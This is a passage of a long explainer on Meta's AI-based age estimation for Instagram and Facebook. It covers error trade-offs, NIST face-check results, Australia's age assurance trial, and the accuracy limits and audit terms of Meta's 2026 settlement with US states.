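Carla can't honestly pass the age check, but a 13-year-old whom Meta has mistaken for a 12-year-old may struggle too. Many children that age have no driving licence or other photo ID, and those with a passport may need a parent to find it. A face check would have to distinguish between children born only months apart. This mistake is also more serious than the one Meta made with Owen, because the child loses the whole account while trying to correct it.

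Other users can also report an account like Carla's in the app or through Meta's help pages. Meta now uses AI models alongside human reviewers to assess these reports. It wrote in May that the AI-driven review was faster and more accurate in its tests than human review alone, but it gave no figures.

After losing the account, Carla could try to open another with an earlier birth date. Meta said in May that it was working to stop suspected under-13s from doing this, but it did not describe how.

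Fortune (2026) reports that the settlement requires Meta to check the ages of a user's friends after it removes that user for being under 13. These checks could help Meta find underage users when a whole class has given false birth dates, but a 13-year-old who gave the right birth date could also face one because of a younger friend.

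## How often does age estimation get it wrong?

Nobody outside Meta knows how often its account-based age estimation is wrong, because the company hasn't published error rates for it. Independent testers have mostly studied facial age estimation instead. In their tests, the best software misjudges the ages of 13- to 16-year-olds by a little under two years on average.

### Missed teens and wrongly flagged adults

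An age-estimation system can mistake a teenager for an adult, which leaves the teenager, called a missed teen, with an adult account. It can also mistake an adult for a teenager, as with Owen, the 22-year-old photographer, in which case Meta restricts the account of someone who told the truth about their age.

A single accuracy figure can obscure how often a program mistakes teenagers for adults or adults for teenagers. Suppose 95% of accounts with adult birth dates really belong to adults. A program that labelled every account "adult" would be 95% accurate but would find no teenagers.

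The numbers in this example are invented to show how the two errors combine. Of 1,000,000 accounts with adult birth dates, 50,000 belong to teenagers and 950,000 to adults. The system catches 90% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 2% of the adults. It therefore moves 45,000 teenagers into Teen Accounts and misses 5,000. It also moves 19,000 adults, who make up about 30% of the 64,000 people moved.

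A 2% error rate can produce that result because this group contains 19 adults for every teenager, so even a small share of the adults is a lot of people. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of adults, it would move 47,500 of them, and adults would be the majority of the people moved.

Meta can reduce either error by changing the threshold, but doing so increases the other. The table uses the same million accounts and the same model, with two more thresholds, both hypothetical.

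| Threshold | Teenagers moved | Missed teens | Wrongly flagged adults | Adults as a share of those moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 70% of teenagers, flags 0.5% of adults) | 35,000 | 15,000 | 4,750 | 12% |
| Middle (90%, 2%) | 45,000 | 5,000 | 19,000 | 30% |
| Low (97%, 6%) | 48,500 | 1,500 | 57,000 | 54% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle wrongly flags about 1.4 more adults for each extra teenager caught. Lowering it from middle to low wrongly flags about 11 more adults for each extra teenager. This ratio usually rises as the threshold falls, because the last teenagers to be caught are the ones whose accounts look most like adults' accounts. To reduce both errors at once, Meta would need a better model or more evidence about each user.

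The results also depend on how many teenagers have lied about their age. If only 10,000 of the million accounts belonged to teenagers, the middle threshold would catch 9,000 of them and flag 19,800 adults, so adults would make up 69% of those moved. The same software could therefore work well in one country and badly in another where fewer teenagers give false birth dates.

The meaning of "false positive" depends on what a test is meant to detect. It is an adult wrongly flagged as a teenager if the test is meant to find teenagers, but a child who gets in if the test is meant to confirm that people are old enough to enter. Meta's settlement with US states uses the second meaning, so the "U18 false positive rate" it limits is the rate at which teens are mistaken for adults.

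### What Meta has published about accuracy

Meta has published neither error rate for account-based age estimation. When it began moving accounts in 2025, it wrote that it was "taking steps to ensure our technology is accurate", but it gave no results. Its closest statement about how often errors occur is in a 2022 technical post, where it wrote that even an accurate AI system "can occasionally get calculations wrong".

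Meta almost certainly has these figures, since it described measuring overall accuracy and accuracy for different groups before using the classifier in a new country. eWeek noted that the May 2026 announcement left out the two error rates, any breakdown by demographic group, and results for users close to 13, 16 or 18. eWeek also noted that Meta hadn't made clear whether a person reviews a flagged account before Meta restricts it.

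The November announcement doesn't seem to have filled the gap. Meta said the worldwide expansion followed tests that had placed more teenagers in age-appropriate settings, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Meta uses AI to place millions of teens in age-appropriate Instagram accounts* (2026). Lowering the threshold would have the same effect, but it would also wrongly flag more adults.

The number of successful appeals would be a poor measure of the error rate. Some wrongly flagged adults won't bother to appeal, especially if they rarely post, and some teenagers will appeal and pass the face check. Teenagers the AI mistakes for adults have nothing to appeal, so they wouldn't appear in the count.

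A proper test would start with a random sample of accounts that list adult birth dates, including accounts the system had not flagged. Testers would then use better evidence to establish each user's age and compare it with the system's estimate. This would be hard because teenagers who lied to get an adult account have little reason to provide identification. Meta could more easily publish its results on the posts that its reviewers have already labelled. Those results would be of some use, though they would provide little information about accounts that rarely post.

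### What US government tests show about faces

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the leading independent test of facial age estimation. Developers volunteer their software, and NIST runs it on photos of people whose ages it knows, including application and border-crossing photos and police mugshots. NIST published the first round of results, covering six programs, in 2024. Kayee Hanaoka, a co-author of the study, described "a wide range in performance among these algorithms".

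The usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. If a program estimates that a 16-year-old is 18 and that a 20-year-old is 19, its errors are two years and one year, and its mean absolute error is 1.5 years.

This error has shrunk. In a 2014 study with a database of 6 million images, the best program had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people, according to NIST. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reported that by October 2024 the leading program, from the French company Idemia, had errors of about 2.75 years on application and border photos. That figure averages results for both sexes and 13 ages. The two studies used different people and photographs, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the improvement.

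The average error was even lower for teenagers. Yoti, which does Meta's face checks, had the lowest error for ages 13 to 16, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. But the same program placed only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in the right age range, and it wrongly placed 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds there. A small average error can still produce these results because the range is only four years wide, so an error of two years will often take someone out of it.

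NIST keeps adding programs to its age estimation test. In the August 2025 update, Yoti again had the lowest error at ages 13 to 16, but Idemia did best on one measure of false positives, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. A buyer who wants to keep children out might therefore choose a different program than a buyer who wants the closest estimate.

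In January 2026 NIST added another Yoti program and one from the Swiss company Privately. It also began to highlight how error varies with the number of pixels between a person's pupils, as Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reported. This distance measures how much facial detail the software has to work with. It matters for a check like Owen's because a selfie taken on a cheap phone in a dim bedroom is a worse picture than a passport photo.

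*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of the field, still relies on older figures. It rates age estimation "low-medium" for assurance, partly because the best programs in NIST's 2024 tests were wrong by about 3 to 5 years for teenagers. Yoti's result from October 2024 was already well below this range. The rating may still be fair for a cutoff at exactly 18, where even a two-year error causes many mistakes.

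### How errors grow close to 18

The average error gives a rough estimate of Owen's chance of failing a face check if we assume that errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. A mean absolute error of 1.88 years then corresponds to a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 2.36 years. The chance that someone of age *a* gets an estimate on the wrong side of 18 is Φ(−|*a* − 18| / 2.36), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

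| Exact age | Mistake | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Taken for an adult | 10% |
| 16 | Taken for an adult | 20% |
| 17 | Taken for an adult | 34% |
| 19 | Taken for a minor | 34% |
| 20 | Taken for a minor | 20% |
| 21 | Taken for a minor | 10% |
| 22 | Taken for a minor | 4% |
| 25 | Taken for a minor | Less than 1% |

These rates are estimates based on the assumptions that an error for 13- to 16-year-olds also applies to adults and that the software is as likely to guess too high as too low.

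Age estimates tend to be too high for young people. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports that a model overestimated the ages of younger people and underestimated those of older people in every image collection the researchers used. The bias changed direction somewhere between the ages of 30 and 40. On one collection, it ran from 3.3 years too high among the youngest people to 4.8 years too low among the oldest. The average bias was almost zero because the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

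This happens because a model can reduce its average error by moving uncertain estimates closer to the middle of the age range. Near 18, the bias makes it easier to pass as an adult. If the software in the table estimated ages one year too high on average, a 17-year-old's chance of passing would rise from 34% to 50%, and a 19-year-old's chance of failing would fall from 34% to 20%.

In the same paper, researchers tested the model on a collection of images that lists both people's real ages and the ages that human viewers guessed. The model's average error was 4.75 years against the real ages but 4.22 years against the guesses. The software was partly estimating how old people look, so a face check is more likely to fail adults who look young for their age.

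Operators can allow for these errors by adding a safety margin. Many British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove they are at least 18, and NIST tests software on a version of this rule, called Challenge 25. Under the assumptions in the table, a 17-year-old would almost never pass as 25, but a 22-year-old would fail about 90% of the time. If Meta used such a margin, very few teenagers could leave a Teen Account by passing a face check, but most adults in their early twenties would need a document to prove their age.

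### Errors by sex, skin tone and disability

Error rates also differ between groups of people. NIST's 2024 evaluation found that performance varied with sex, country of birth, age and image quality, according to eWeek. The error rate for a particular group can therefore be much higher than the overall average.

Researchers know least about how accurate age estimation is near the legal age limits. *Facial Age Estimation* (2025), a research roadmap, points out that testing a limit of 13, 16 or 18 requires many pictures of children on either side of it, and that access to such pictures is highly restricted. Splitting a small collection by sex and skin tone may leave too few pictures of 17-year-old girls with dark skin, for example, to give a reliable error rate. The roadmap also notes that others have documented differences in performance by gender, ethnicity and age.

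Having too few training pictures can cause errors as well as hide them. *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* (2025) reports a test on MORPH II, a widely used collection of police photographs. The model had its lowest error for people aged 15 to 24, and the paper links the error in each age range to the number of training pictures. The low error is encouraging for a check at 18, but the range includes both minors and adults, so its average error doesn't show how often the model mistook a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor.

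The effect of disability on age checks gets less attention. Some genetic conditions change the shape of the face or slow growth, which could make an adult look like a child to software trained on people without those conditions. Instagram's video selfie also requires users to turn their heads in four directions, which some disabled people cannot do.

Account-based estimation could treat groups unequally in other ways that tests on faces would not reveal. A model trained mostly on English may miss a mention of a school year in Hausa. An adult who has an intellectual disability or is still learning the language may write in a way that the model associates with teenagers.

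### Why tests on faces say little about accounts

Face checks and account-based estimation fail on different people. A 45-year-old who teaches ninth grade would pass almost any face check, but software that relies on mentions of school might classify them as a teenager. A 13-year-old who only watches videos could easily fail a face check but give the account-based system almost no evidence of their age. NIST found that face-check errors are concentrated close to the age limit. Errors in account-based estimation may depend more on a person's job, friends and habits.

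The amount of evidence also varies more between Instagram accounts than between the photographs in a NIST test. Every photograph shows a face, but an account may contain thousands of comments or none. For a user who writes a lot, the account could be the better source, because a birthday message can show the exact date they turn 18, which a face can't.

Each photograph in NIST's tests shows the person whose age the software has to estimate, but an account may have more than one user. Among Australian 8- to 12-year-olds on social media, 54% used a parent's or carer's account, according to eSafety figures that eWeek reported. If a mother and her young son share an account, the system may correctly judge that the owner is an adult and still leave the child with adult settings.

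Finally, Meta has to find teenagers who lied about their age, because it is looking among accounts that list adult birth dates. These teenagers may have more adult interests than others, or may have joined too young. A system that does well on teenagers who gave their real ages could do worse on them.

Face tests are directly relevant at the next stage, when a user appeals. Suppose half of the 45,000 teenagers moved at the middle threshold try the face check, and 20% of those pass as adults. That gives 4,500 of them their adult accounts back. Adding the 5,000 teenagers the system never caught brings the total missed to 9,500, and the share of teenagers in Teen Accounts falls from 90% to 81%.

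### Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial

Australia ran the broadest recent trial of age checks before its minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The government paid for the trial, and the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, carried it out.

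The main conclusion of Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) is that age assurance can work in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively". It also states that the trial "independently validated" vendors' claims against the trial's own criteria. The volume on biometric methods, Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), adds that there is no single approach to age estimation and that operators must adapt it to the setting.

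The trial used "age estimation" only for methods that measure the body. It used "age inference" for methods that draw conclusions from other facts about a person, as Meta does with bios and birthday messages. The evidence for age inference was much weaker than the main conclusion suggests.

For the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025), evaluators assessed nine providers of age inference by reading the companies' documents and interviewing their staff. They did not try out the systems or check their accuracy on any data. One of their criteria was accuracy "as claimed". The summary states that several participants "demonstrated high accuracy in real-world use cases", but the evaluators had no way of knowing whether that was true.

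The volume is more useful on which clues are reliable. Being on the electoral roll is a strong sign of adulthood, because Australians must be 18 to vote. Attending Year 9 is a moderately strong sign that someone is between 13 and 15. The evaluators considered content engagement and account activity patterns weak signs, and wrote that vendors typically combined them with other clues or used them for early screening. They had low confidence in using slang to identify younger children. Meta uses all these kinds of evidence except the electoral roll.

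The trial's evaluators also said that a good clue can mislead if it is about someone else, such as another member of the household, or if it is out of date. A caption from 2021 that mentions Year 9 was good evidence that its writer was about 14 then, but the writer is now an adult. Software that ignored the date would wrongly flag that person as a teenager.

Some vendors disregarded inferences that were too close to call, sending people who seemed to be between about 17½ and 18½ to a biometric check instead. Another participant used typing, navigation speed and requests for help to identify likely under-13s, who then faced a stronger check. Meta, by contrast, changes the settings first and lets the user object afterwards.

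Critics objected to the rest of the trial as well. John Pane, the chair of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over the preliminary report and press release, according to the group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*. The group accused the organisers of making claims that their own evidence contradicted.

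The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group, argued that the trial had recommended a system that would mistake more than 40% of 10-year-olds for over-16s. It also criticised the trial for a failure to work on First Nations people and a lack of evidence on disabled people. The 40% figure is for one system among dozens and comes from a group hostile to the policy. In the more sympathetic trade press, Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* also reported that the trial's organisers acknowledged problems with checks at 13, but that the technology was improving quickly.

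The trial supports the claim that companies can build and run such systems in Australia, but it provides no error rate that applies to Meta's.

### Age prediction at YouTube and OpenAI

YouTube has also introduced AI that estimates age from how people use its service. eWeek reported concerns that adults might have to prove their age if the software mistook them for minors. YouTube was already looking for children under 13 before Meta announced its visual analysis. In a February 2025 report, eSafety listed it with TikTok, Twitch and Snapchat as services that used tools to find them proactively.

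The closest parallel to Meta's system may be ChatGPT's. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that uses behaviour and account information to estimate whether a user is under 18. Teenagers who give their real age get extra safeguards automatically, so the model, like Meta's, is mainly meant to find those who don't.

Even a precise error rate for ChatGPT would be a poor guide to Instagram, because the two services have different evidence of a user's age. Chatbot users may ask for help with algebra homework, which is good evidence of age, although parents ask about it too. Instagram users have classmates who follow them and relatives who wish them a happy birthday in the comments. Each company would have to measure its errors on its own users, and measure them again when people's habits change.

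### What happens when teenagers try to avoid detection

Teenagers who learn which clues Meta looks for may reveal less about themselves and tell their friends to do the same. A model that caught 90% of teenagers when few of them knew about it might catch fewer a year later. Meta can retrain the model, but needs new examples of the teenagers it misses, and those are the hardest to find.

Ordinary tests don't measure how well age estimation handles people trying to pass as older, because the people in passport photos and mugshots usually aren't trying to. The Australian evaluators reviewed age-inference vendors' descriptions of their safeguards against faked activity, and counted seven of the nine vendors as having protection against spoofing. The evaluators did not try to fool the systems, so their findings can't show how the systems would perform against a 16-year-old determined to get past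 them.

Most adults don't expect Meta to take them for teenagers, so they have much less reason to change what they post. The teacher, for example, will keep mentioning ninth grade. If Meta lowered the threshold to catch teenagers who had become more careful, it would flag more adults like the teacher, and the most careful teenagers might still avoid detection.

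## What does the 2026 settlement with US states require of Meta's age checks?

The settlement requires Meta to check the age of every Instagram and Facebook user in the participating states by late August 2027. It limits how often Meta's methods may misclassify teenagers as adults, but sets no limit on the reverse error. Because Meta has published neither error rate, these limits are the closest thing to a public standard for its account-based system.

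### The lawsuit and the trial

In 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court in California. They alleged that the company had designed Instagram and Facebook to make young people use them compulsively, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, which COPPA forbids. Nine attorneys general also sued in their own states, according to PBS.

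According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, the trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and 29 states took part. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) describes it as a bellwether, or test trial, involving California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. They wanted about $200 billion in penalties and changes to the apps. The two sides settled just after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began to testify.

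Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment on 26 August, the same day the parties requested it. Meta denies the allegations, and the judgment is not an admission of liability. But it makes the terms legally binding, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) points out. The states can ask the court to enforce them, whereas Meta could have dropped its earlier promises about Teen Accounts at any time.

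The lawsuit was mainly about features that keep teenagers on the apps. The remedy includes age checks because the new limits only work on users Meta knows to be teenagers. For example, a two-hour daily limit would not apply to a 15-year-old who Meta thinks is 22.

### What the $16.7, $17.1 and $18 billion totals count

Press reports and officials gave three totals for the money, which cover different claims and different states.

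| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $16.7 billion | The most Meta could pay under the multistate child-safety settlement |
| $17.1 billion | The same, plus about $459 million for older claims over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data without their consent |
| About $18 billion | Meta's total for 52 attorneys general, including a separate deal with Texas |

ComplexDiscovery, a publication on law and data, found that the published documents don't fully explain how these figures fit together. The figures add up if Meta's total includes Texas but excludes the Cambridge Analytica money. Texas could receive up to $1.335 billion, and adding that to $16.7 billion gives about $18 billion.

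The guaranteed amounts fit the same explanation. New Jersey's attorney general put the multistate deal's minimum at $12.1 billion, according to PPC Land. Subtracting the Cambridge Analytica money and adding Texas's guaranteed $1.05 billion gives $12.7 billion. Meta has agreed to pay that amount over ten years whatever its rivals do, according to its *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

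Whether the states receive the other $5.3 billion depends on those rivals. Meta names two conditions: YouTube and TikTok must adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age assurance, and each must pay a matching amount. The agreement also includes Snap, the owner of Snapchat, according to ComplexDiscovery, although the payment condition covers only companies with annual profits above $10 billion. The rivals' age checks for 13- to 17-year-olds must be at least as strict as Meta's and be independently audited for at least five years.

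### Who has to go through an age check

Section II.A of the agreement requires Meta to apply at least one age-check method to each user in the participating states within a year. Meta can use a commercial method, such as the face check sold by Yoti, or its own, such as account-based estimation. If Meta builds a method that works the same way as a commercial one, it counts as commercial, so Meta can't avoid the stricter limits on commercial methods by copying one.

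Most existing users may never notice the check, because account-based estimation requires no action from them. The agreement is less clear about existing users who refuse to take a face check or provide a document. EFF expects Meta to treat them as teenagers unless it can establish from other evidence that they are adults.

New users get protective settings until Meta has assessed their age. If it hasn't done so within 14 days, it must treat them as teenagers whatever birth date they gave. Under a partial exception, users who say they are adults receive protections defined elsewhere in the section, so their settings may differ from a 15-year-old's. New accounts may not gather enough birthday messages and friends in two weeks for Meta to estimate age from them, so it may have to ask many new users to show their face or a document.

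If a user passes an age check but their later activity suggests that a teenager cheated it, Meta must ask for another. Meta must also give users it believes are minors a conspicuous way to appeal, answer appeals promptly and state a basis for its decision. Owen, the 22-year-old photographer in Ohio, should therefore learn something about why Meta rejected his appeal, which Meta had not promised in its own announcements.

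### The limits on missed teens

The agreement measures accuracy by the U18 false positive rate. According to ComplexDiscovery, this is the percentage of 13- to 17-year-olds whom Meta wrongly classifies as adults, excluding cases of "method circumvention". The maximum allowed rate depends on the user's age and on who developed the method.

| Method | Age | Limit after one year | Limit after two years |
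|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from another company | 13–15 | 3% | 3% |
| Bought from another company | 16–17 | 10% | 10% |
| Meta's own | 13–15 | 7% | 5% |
| Meta's own | 16–17 | 14% | 10% |

None of the settlement's error limits applies before late August 2027, so none was in force when Meta expanded the system in November 2026.

An accredited outside organisation must test every method each year. If Meta relies on a commercial method, it can get a "presumption of compliance", so the states would have to show that it had broken the accuracy rules. To qualify, Meta must have a current certificate for the method, run the method with the settings the testers used, and give the testers complete information. It must not interfere with the method or wilfully ignore conditions that make it less accurate.

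Meta gets no such presumption for its own methods and must monitor them continuously. It can therefore use its own software and get a looser limit for 13- to 15-year-olds, or use someone else's and get a stronger legal position.

The exclusion for circumvention makes the limits easier to meet. If a 15-year-old gets an older sister to take the face check, the software may estimate the sister's age correctly, and the agreement doesn't count this as an error. The exclusion is reasonable in a test of software, but the share of teenagers with adult accounts could be well above the limit.

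Circumvention is harder to define for account-based estimation. A teenager's deleting the school year from a bio to avoid detection might count. Giving a false birth date probably doesn't, because the agreement treats age checks as something Meta does beyond asking for a date. If false birth dates counted, the rate would exclude the teenagers the system is supposed to find.

### How many teenagers Meta could still miss

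The definition appears to include teenagers who gave their real age. Meta already treats them as teenagers, so it makes almost no mistakes about them. Counting them lowers the error rate but doesn't show whether Meta can find the teenagers who claim to be adults.

Suppose a town has 1,000 Instagram users aged 13 to 15, of whom 900 gave their real birth dates and 100 gave adult ones. Under the first-year limit of 7%, Meta can misclassify up to 70 of the 1,000 as adults. All 70 could be among the 100 who gave false dates, so Meta could comply while identifying only 30 of those 100 as teenagers.

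More generally, if a share *p* of teenagers have accounts with adult birth dates and the limit is *c*, Meta can miss up to *c*/*p* of that group, or all of them if *c* is at least *p*. The table shows this maximum share for four possible values of *p*.

| Limit | 5% have adult dates | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (bought-in, ages 13–15) | 60% | 30% | 15% | 8% |
| 5% (Meta's own, 13–15, year two) | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
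| 7% (Meta's own, 13–15, year one) | 100% | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| 10% (16–17, bought-in or Meta's own in year two) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 14% (Meta's own, 16–17, year one) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 35% |

If a tenth of 16- and 17-year-olds have adult birth dates on their accounts, Meta could meet the 10% limit without finding any of them. The limits require much more of Meta if lying about age is common.

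Testers could avoid this problem by hiding the typed birth date from the software, so that it had to judge each account on other evidence. The account of a 14-year-old who gave their real age would then be a real test, and a 5% limit would be hard to meet. The test would still be imperfect, because teenagers who pretend to be adults may also be more careful about what they post.

The clause that sets the limits doesn't require testers to hide the birth date on an account, or to report separately on accounts with adult birth dates. The states could have closed this gap by setting a separate limit for those accounts, but testers would then have had to find enough teenagers who use them and establish their real ages.

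The limits also apply to each method separately, and Meta uses several. Suppose account-based estimation misses 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, and the other 90% all try a face check that wrongly passes 10% of them. Another 9% then get adult accounts, for a total of 19%, even though both methods are within their limits. The real total would probably be lower because many teenagers would never try the face check.

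### No limit on wrongly flagged adults

Adults wrongly flagged as teenagers can appeal, but EFF concludes that the agreement "generally shows little concern" for them. Software that labelled everybody a teenager would have a U18 false positive rate of zero, and so would meet every limit in the table.

The limits could affect adults who take face checks. The earlier table of face-check errors is based on an assumed standard deviation of 2.36 years around a person's true age. With that spread, software that passed everyone it estimated to be at least 18 would pass about 34% of 16- and 17-year-olds, more than three times the 10% limit. To meet the limit, Meta would have to require an estimate of just over 20.

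That change would make the check much harder for young adults. Owen's chance of failing at 22 would rise from 4% to about 21%, and someone who is exactly 19 would fail about two-thirds of the time. Young adults who failed could still use a document if they had one.

Meta has its own reason to avoid flagging too many adults as teens, since people who lose their feed after two hours see fewer advertisements. This incentive may protect adults better than anything in Section II.A. It also gives Meta a reason to miss nearly as many teens as the limits allow, because catching more would mean flagging more adults, who would then spend less time on its apps.

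### New York's stricter age bands

New York joined the settlement and also wrote its own accuracy rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, a 2024 state law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. The rules take effect on 25 January 2027, about seven months before the settlement's first limits do.

New York sets maximum error rates for five age bands, from 0.1% for children aged 7 and under to 15% for 17-year-olds, according to ComplexDiscovery. It also requires age-check methods to detect 98% of attempts to get around them, whereas the settlement excludes successful attempts from its error rate.

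New York's separate limit for 17-year-olds is useful because most errors occur close to 18. Suppose a method mistakes 4% of 16-year-olds and 16% of 17-year-olds for adults. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is 10%, which meets the settlement's limit, but the 16% exceeds New York's limit for 17-year-olds. A method that mistook 12% of both ages for adults would fail the settlement's limit but meet New York's for 17-year-olds.

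ComplexDiscovery advises against ranking the two sets of rules, because they leave out different cases. New York's basic standard excludes people who refuse to provide information and results too uncertain to use. A second standard, with the same percentages, counts the uncertain results. This discourages a company from lowering its error rate by declining to judge anyone who looks close to 18.

### The under-13 model and the COPPA release

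The agreement also requires Meta to develop the U13 Age Model, software that predicts which users are under 13. Meta has a year to build, train and begin testing a prototype. The model is meant to identify users like Carla, the 11-year-old in Tucson who told Instagram she was 13.

Training such a model requires examples of children's accounts, but Meta had said in May that it did not train its AI on them. The agreement allows Meta to keep data from under-13 accounts to develop, train, test and measure the model. Without this permission, keeping the data could expose Meta to lawsuits under COPPA, one of the laws the states had just accused it of breaking.

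The attorneys general therefore gave up past, present and future claims against Meta under COPPA and similar state laws, but only over data that Meta keeps solely to improve how it finds and removes children under 13. This release doesn't cover data used for advertising, marketing or tuning Meta's algorithms. It also doesn't bind the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal enforcer of COPPA, or states outside the agreement.

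Meta's duty to build the prototype depends on this release and on the FTC continuing to apply its policy statement on COPPA enforcement. Among lawyers quoted by ComplexDiscovery, Philip Yannella of Blank Rome called such limits on data use "pretty typical for privacy compliance", while Peter Jackson of Greenberg Glusker said the age-check provisions showed signs of "a heavy, and perhaps hasty, negotiation".

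The settlement sets fixed error limits for teenagers but not for the under-13 model. Meta must use "best efforts" to match the lowest false positive rate of any qualifying commercial method. At the end of the first year, Meta must set a "reasonably achievable" target for enforcement against under-13 accounts, then run the model on all Facebook and Instagram accounts to help meet that target. It must explain any shortfall to an auditor and repeat the process for the third year.

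Meta must also certify each year how many under-13 accounts it has acted against on each app. This count will include 13-year-olds whom Meta wrongly removed, and it won't measure how many younger children remain. The "millions of accounts" that Meta says it has moved into Teen Accounts is a figure with the same weaknesses.

### What Meta must delete

Meta may keep age-check data only as long as needed to determine a user's age. It must then queue the data for deletion immediately and delete it within a "reasonable period of time". EFF objects that the agreement doesn't define that period. The rule also covers data that vendors such as Yoti collect for their own methods. It applies to data from users Meta knows are under 13 as well, except what Meta needs for the U13 Age Model.

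Meta can keep records of which check a user went through if it needs them to detect cheating. It must delete them within 90 days after it stops needing them, so it could hold some for much longer than 90 days.

The rule doesn't apply to the user's stated age or to the result of the check, so the agreement doesn't limit how long Meta can keep the label "teen" or "adult".

The deletion rule covers data that Meta collects itself only if Meta collects it for the "sole purpose" of checking age. That includes video selfies but not bios, likes and lists of friends, which Meta collects to run its apps and sell advertising. The rule therefore doesn't seem to cover most of the evidence used in account-based estimation.

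### The auditor

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies and report to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. The auditor can see raw data, internal documents and communications, and can speak to staff. Each year Meta must supply evidence on its age-check methods, and if it decides not to adopt a new industry development, it must record why.

This should give the states much better information than outsiders have had. Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but the auditor will probably leave before they end. The auditor's work starts two months after the settlement takes effect and finishes 120 days after the fifth final report. If there is one such report a year, there will be no auditor for the second half of that period.

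It is also unclear whether the public will ever see the error rates. The settlement leaves open claims by individuals and school districts, and thousands of those cases are continuing, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers could ask a court to make Meta hand over its test results, and the error rates might then become public.

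### Where the obligations stop

The judgment covers Facebook and Instagram in 47 states, the District of Columbia and the participating territories. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement. Meta's count of 52 attorneys general includes the Texas attorney general, but Texas made a separate agreement and is not part of the federal judgment. It had never joined the federal case or sued Meta on its own over these claims.

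The Texas deal also includes stricter age assurance and a two-hour limit. ComplexDiscovery had found no published text of the deal by 29 August and could not establish whether it included deletion rules, an auditor or a release. Teenagers in Texas may get much the same settings as those in Oklahoma, but without the same legal guarantees about how Meta checks ages.

The judgment did not require Meta to extend account-based estimation to the rest of the world in November, or to plan it for Threads. Sofía, the 15-year-old in Guadalajara, may benefit if Meta improves its software to satisfy American states, because Meta may well use the same software in Mexico. But Meta could set a different threshold there, and no US limit would apply if the model worked badly in Spanish.

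Meta connects the settlement only loosely to its wider work on age detection. In August, it announced that the new protections would apply to "participating US states and territories". It also said it was strengthening its technology for finding 13- to 17-year-olds who have listed adult birth dates, and didn't restrict that work to the United States. Meta had already described this technology in May as part of its own continuing efforts, so the settlement turned an existing project into a legal duty in the participating states and territories.

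### What supporters and critics say

Meta has a year to put the age checks in place, but it must introduce most of the settlement's new settings within months. From February to August 2027, the time limits may therefore miss many teenagers whose accounts list adult birth dates. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the age checks as "robust" and emphasises the shorter deadline.

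Some critics think the states settled for too little. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wrote that the "payouts are peanuts" compared with the harm, according to Newsday. New Mexico had already won a jury verdict against Meta. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the deal was weaker than what his state had secured on its own, as Gioino reported in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026).

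Privacy groups make a different objection, which a tougher settlement of the same kind would not resolve. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, credited the states with holding Meta accountable for its designs but wanted action on its underlying data practices. EFF argues that the states should have pressed Meta to collect less information about its users, and that the age checks lead it to collect more.

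Calvert, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also reports an objection that some of the changes might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech if a legislature imposed them. Because Meta agreed to the changes, the court approved them without a contested ruling on that question. Other companies could still raise the objection if a state tried to impose the same terms by law.

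## What has happened in countries that bar younger teenagers from social media?

In most countries, Meta restricts an account if its AI estimates that a user who gave an adult birth date is 15. Where the law bars 15-year-olds from social media, Meta can shut the account down instead, as Dominican Republic Post's *Meta’s AI age-check goes global* (2026) explains.

Australia was the first country to ban under-16s from holding social media accounts, and its law took effect on 10 December 2025. Meta says it removed more than 1.5 million Instagram and Facebook accounts there in the first year. But a survey by the regulator, eSafety, suggests that most children who had a social media account before the ban still had at least one three months after it began.

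A minimum age of 16 makes age estimation harder. If Sofía, the invented 15-year-old in Guadalajara, lived in Sydney, Meta would have to work out that she was under 16, not just under 18. Her school year might not be enough to tell, because classmates turn 16 at different times. Mistakes are also more serious than with Teen Accounts, because a 16-year-old whom Meta takes for 15 loses the whole account until they can prove their age.

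### What platforms must do in Australia

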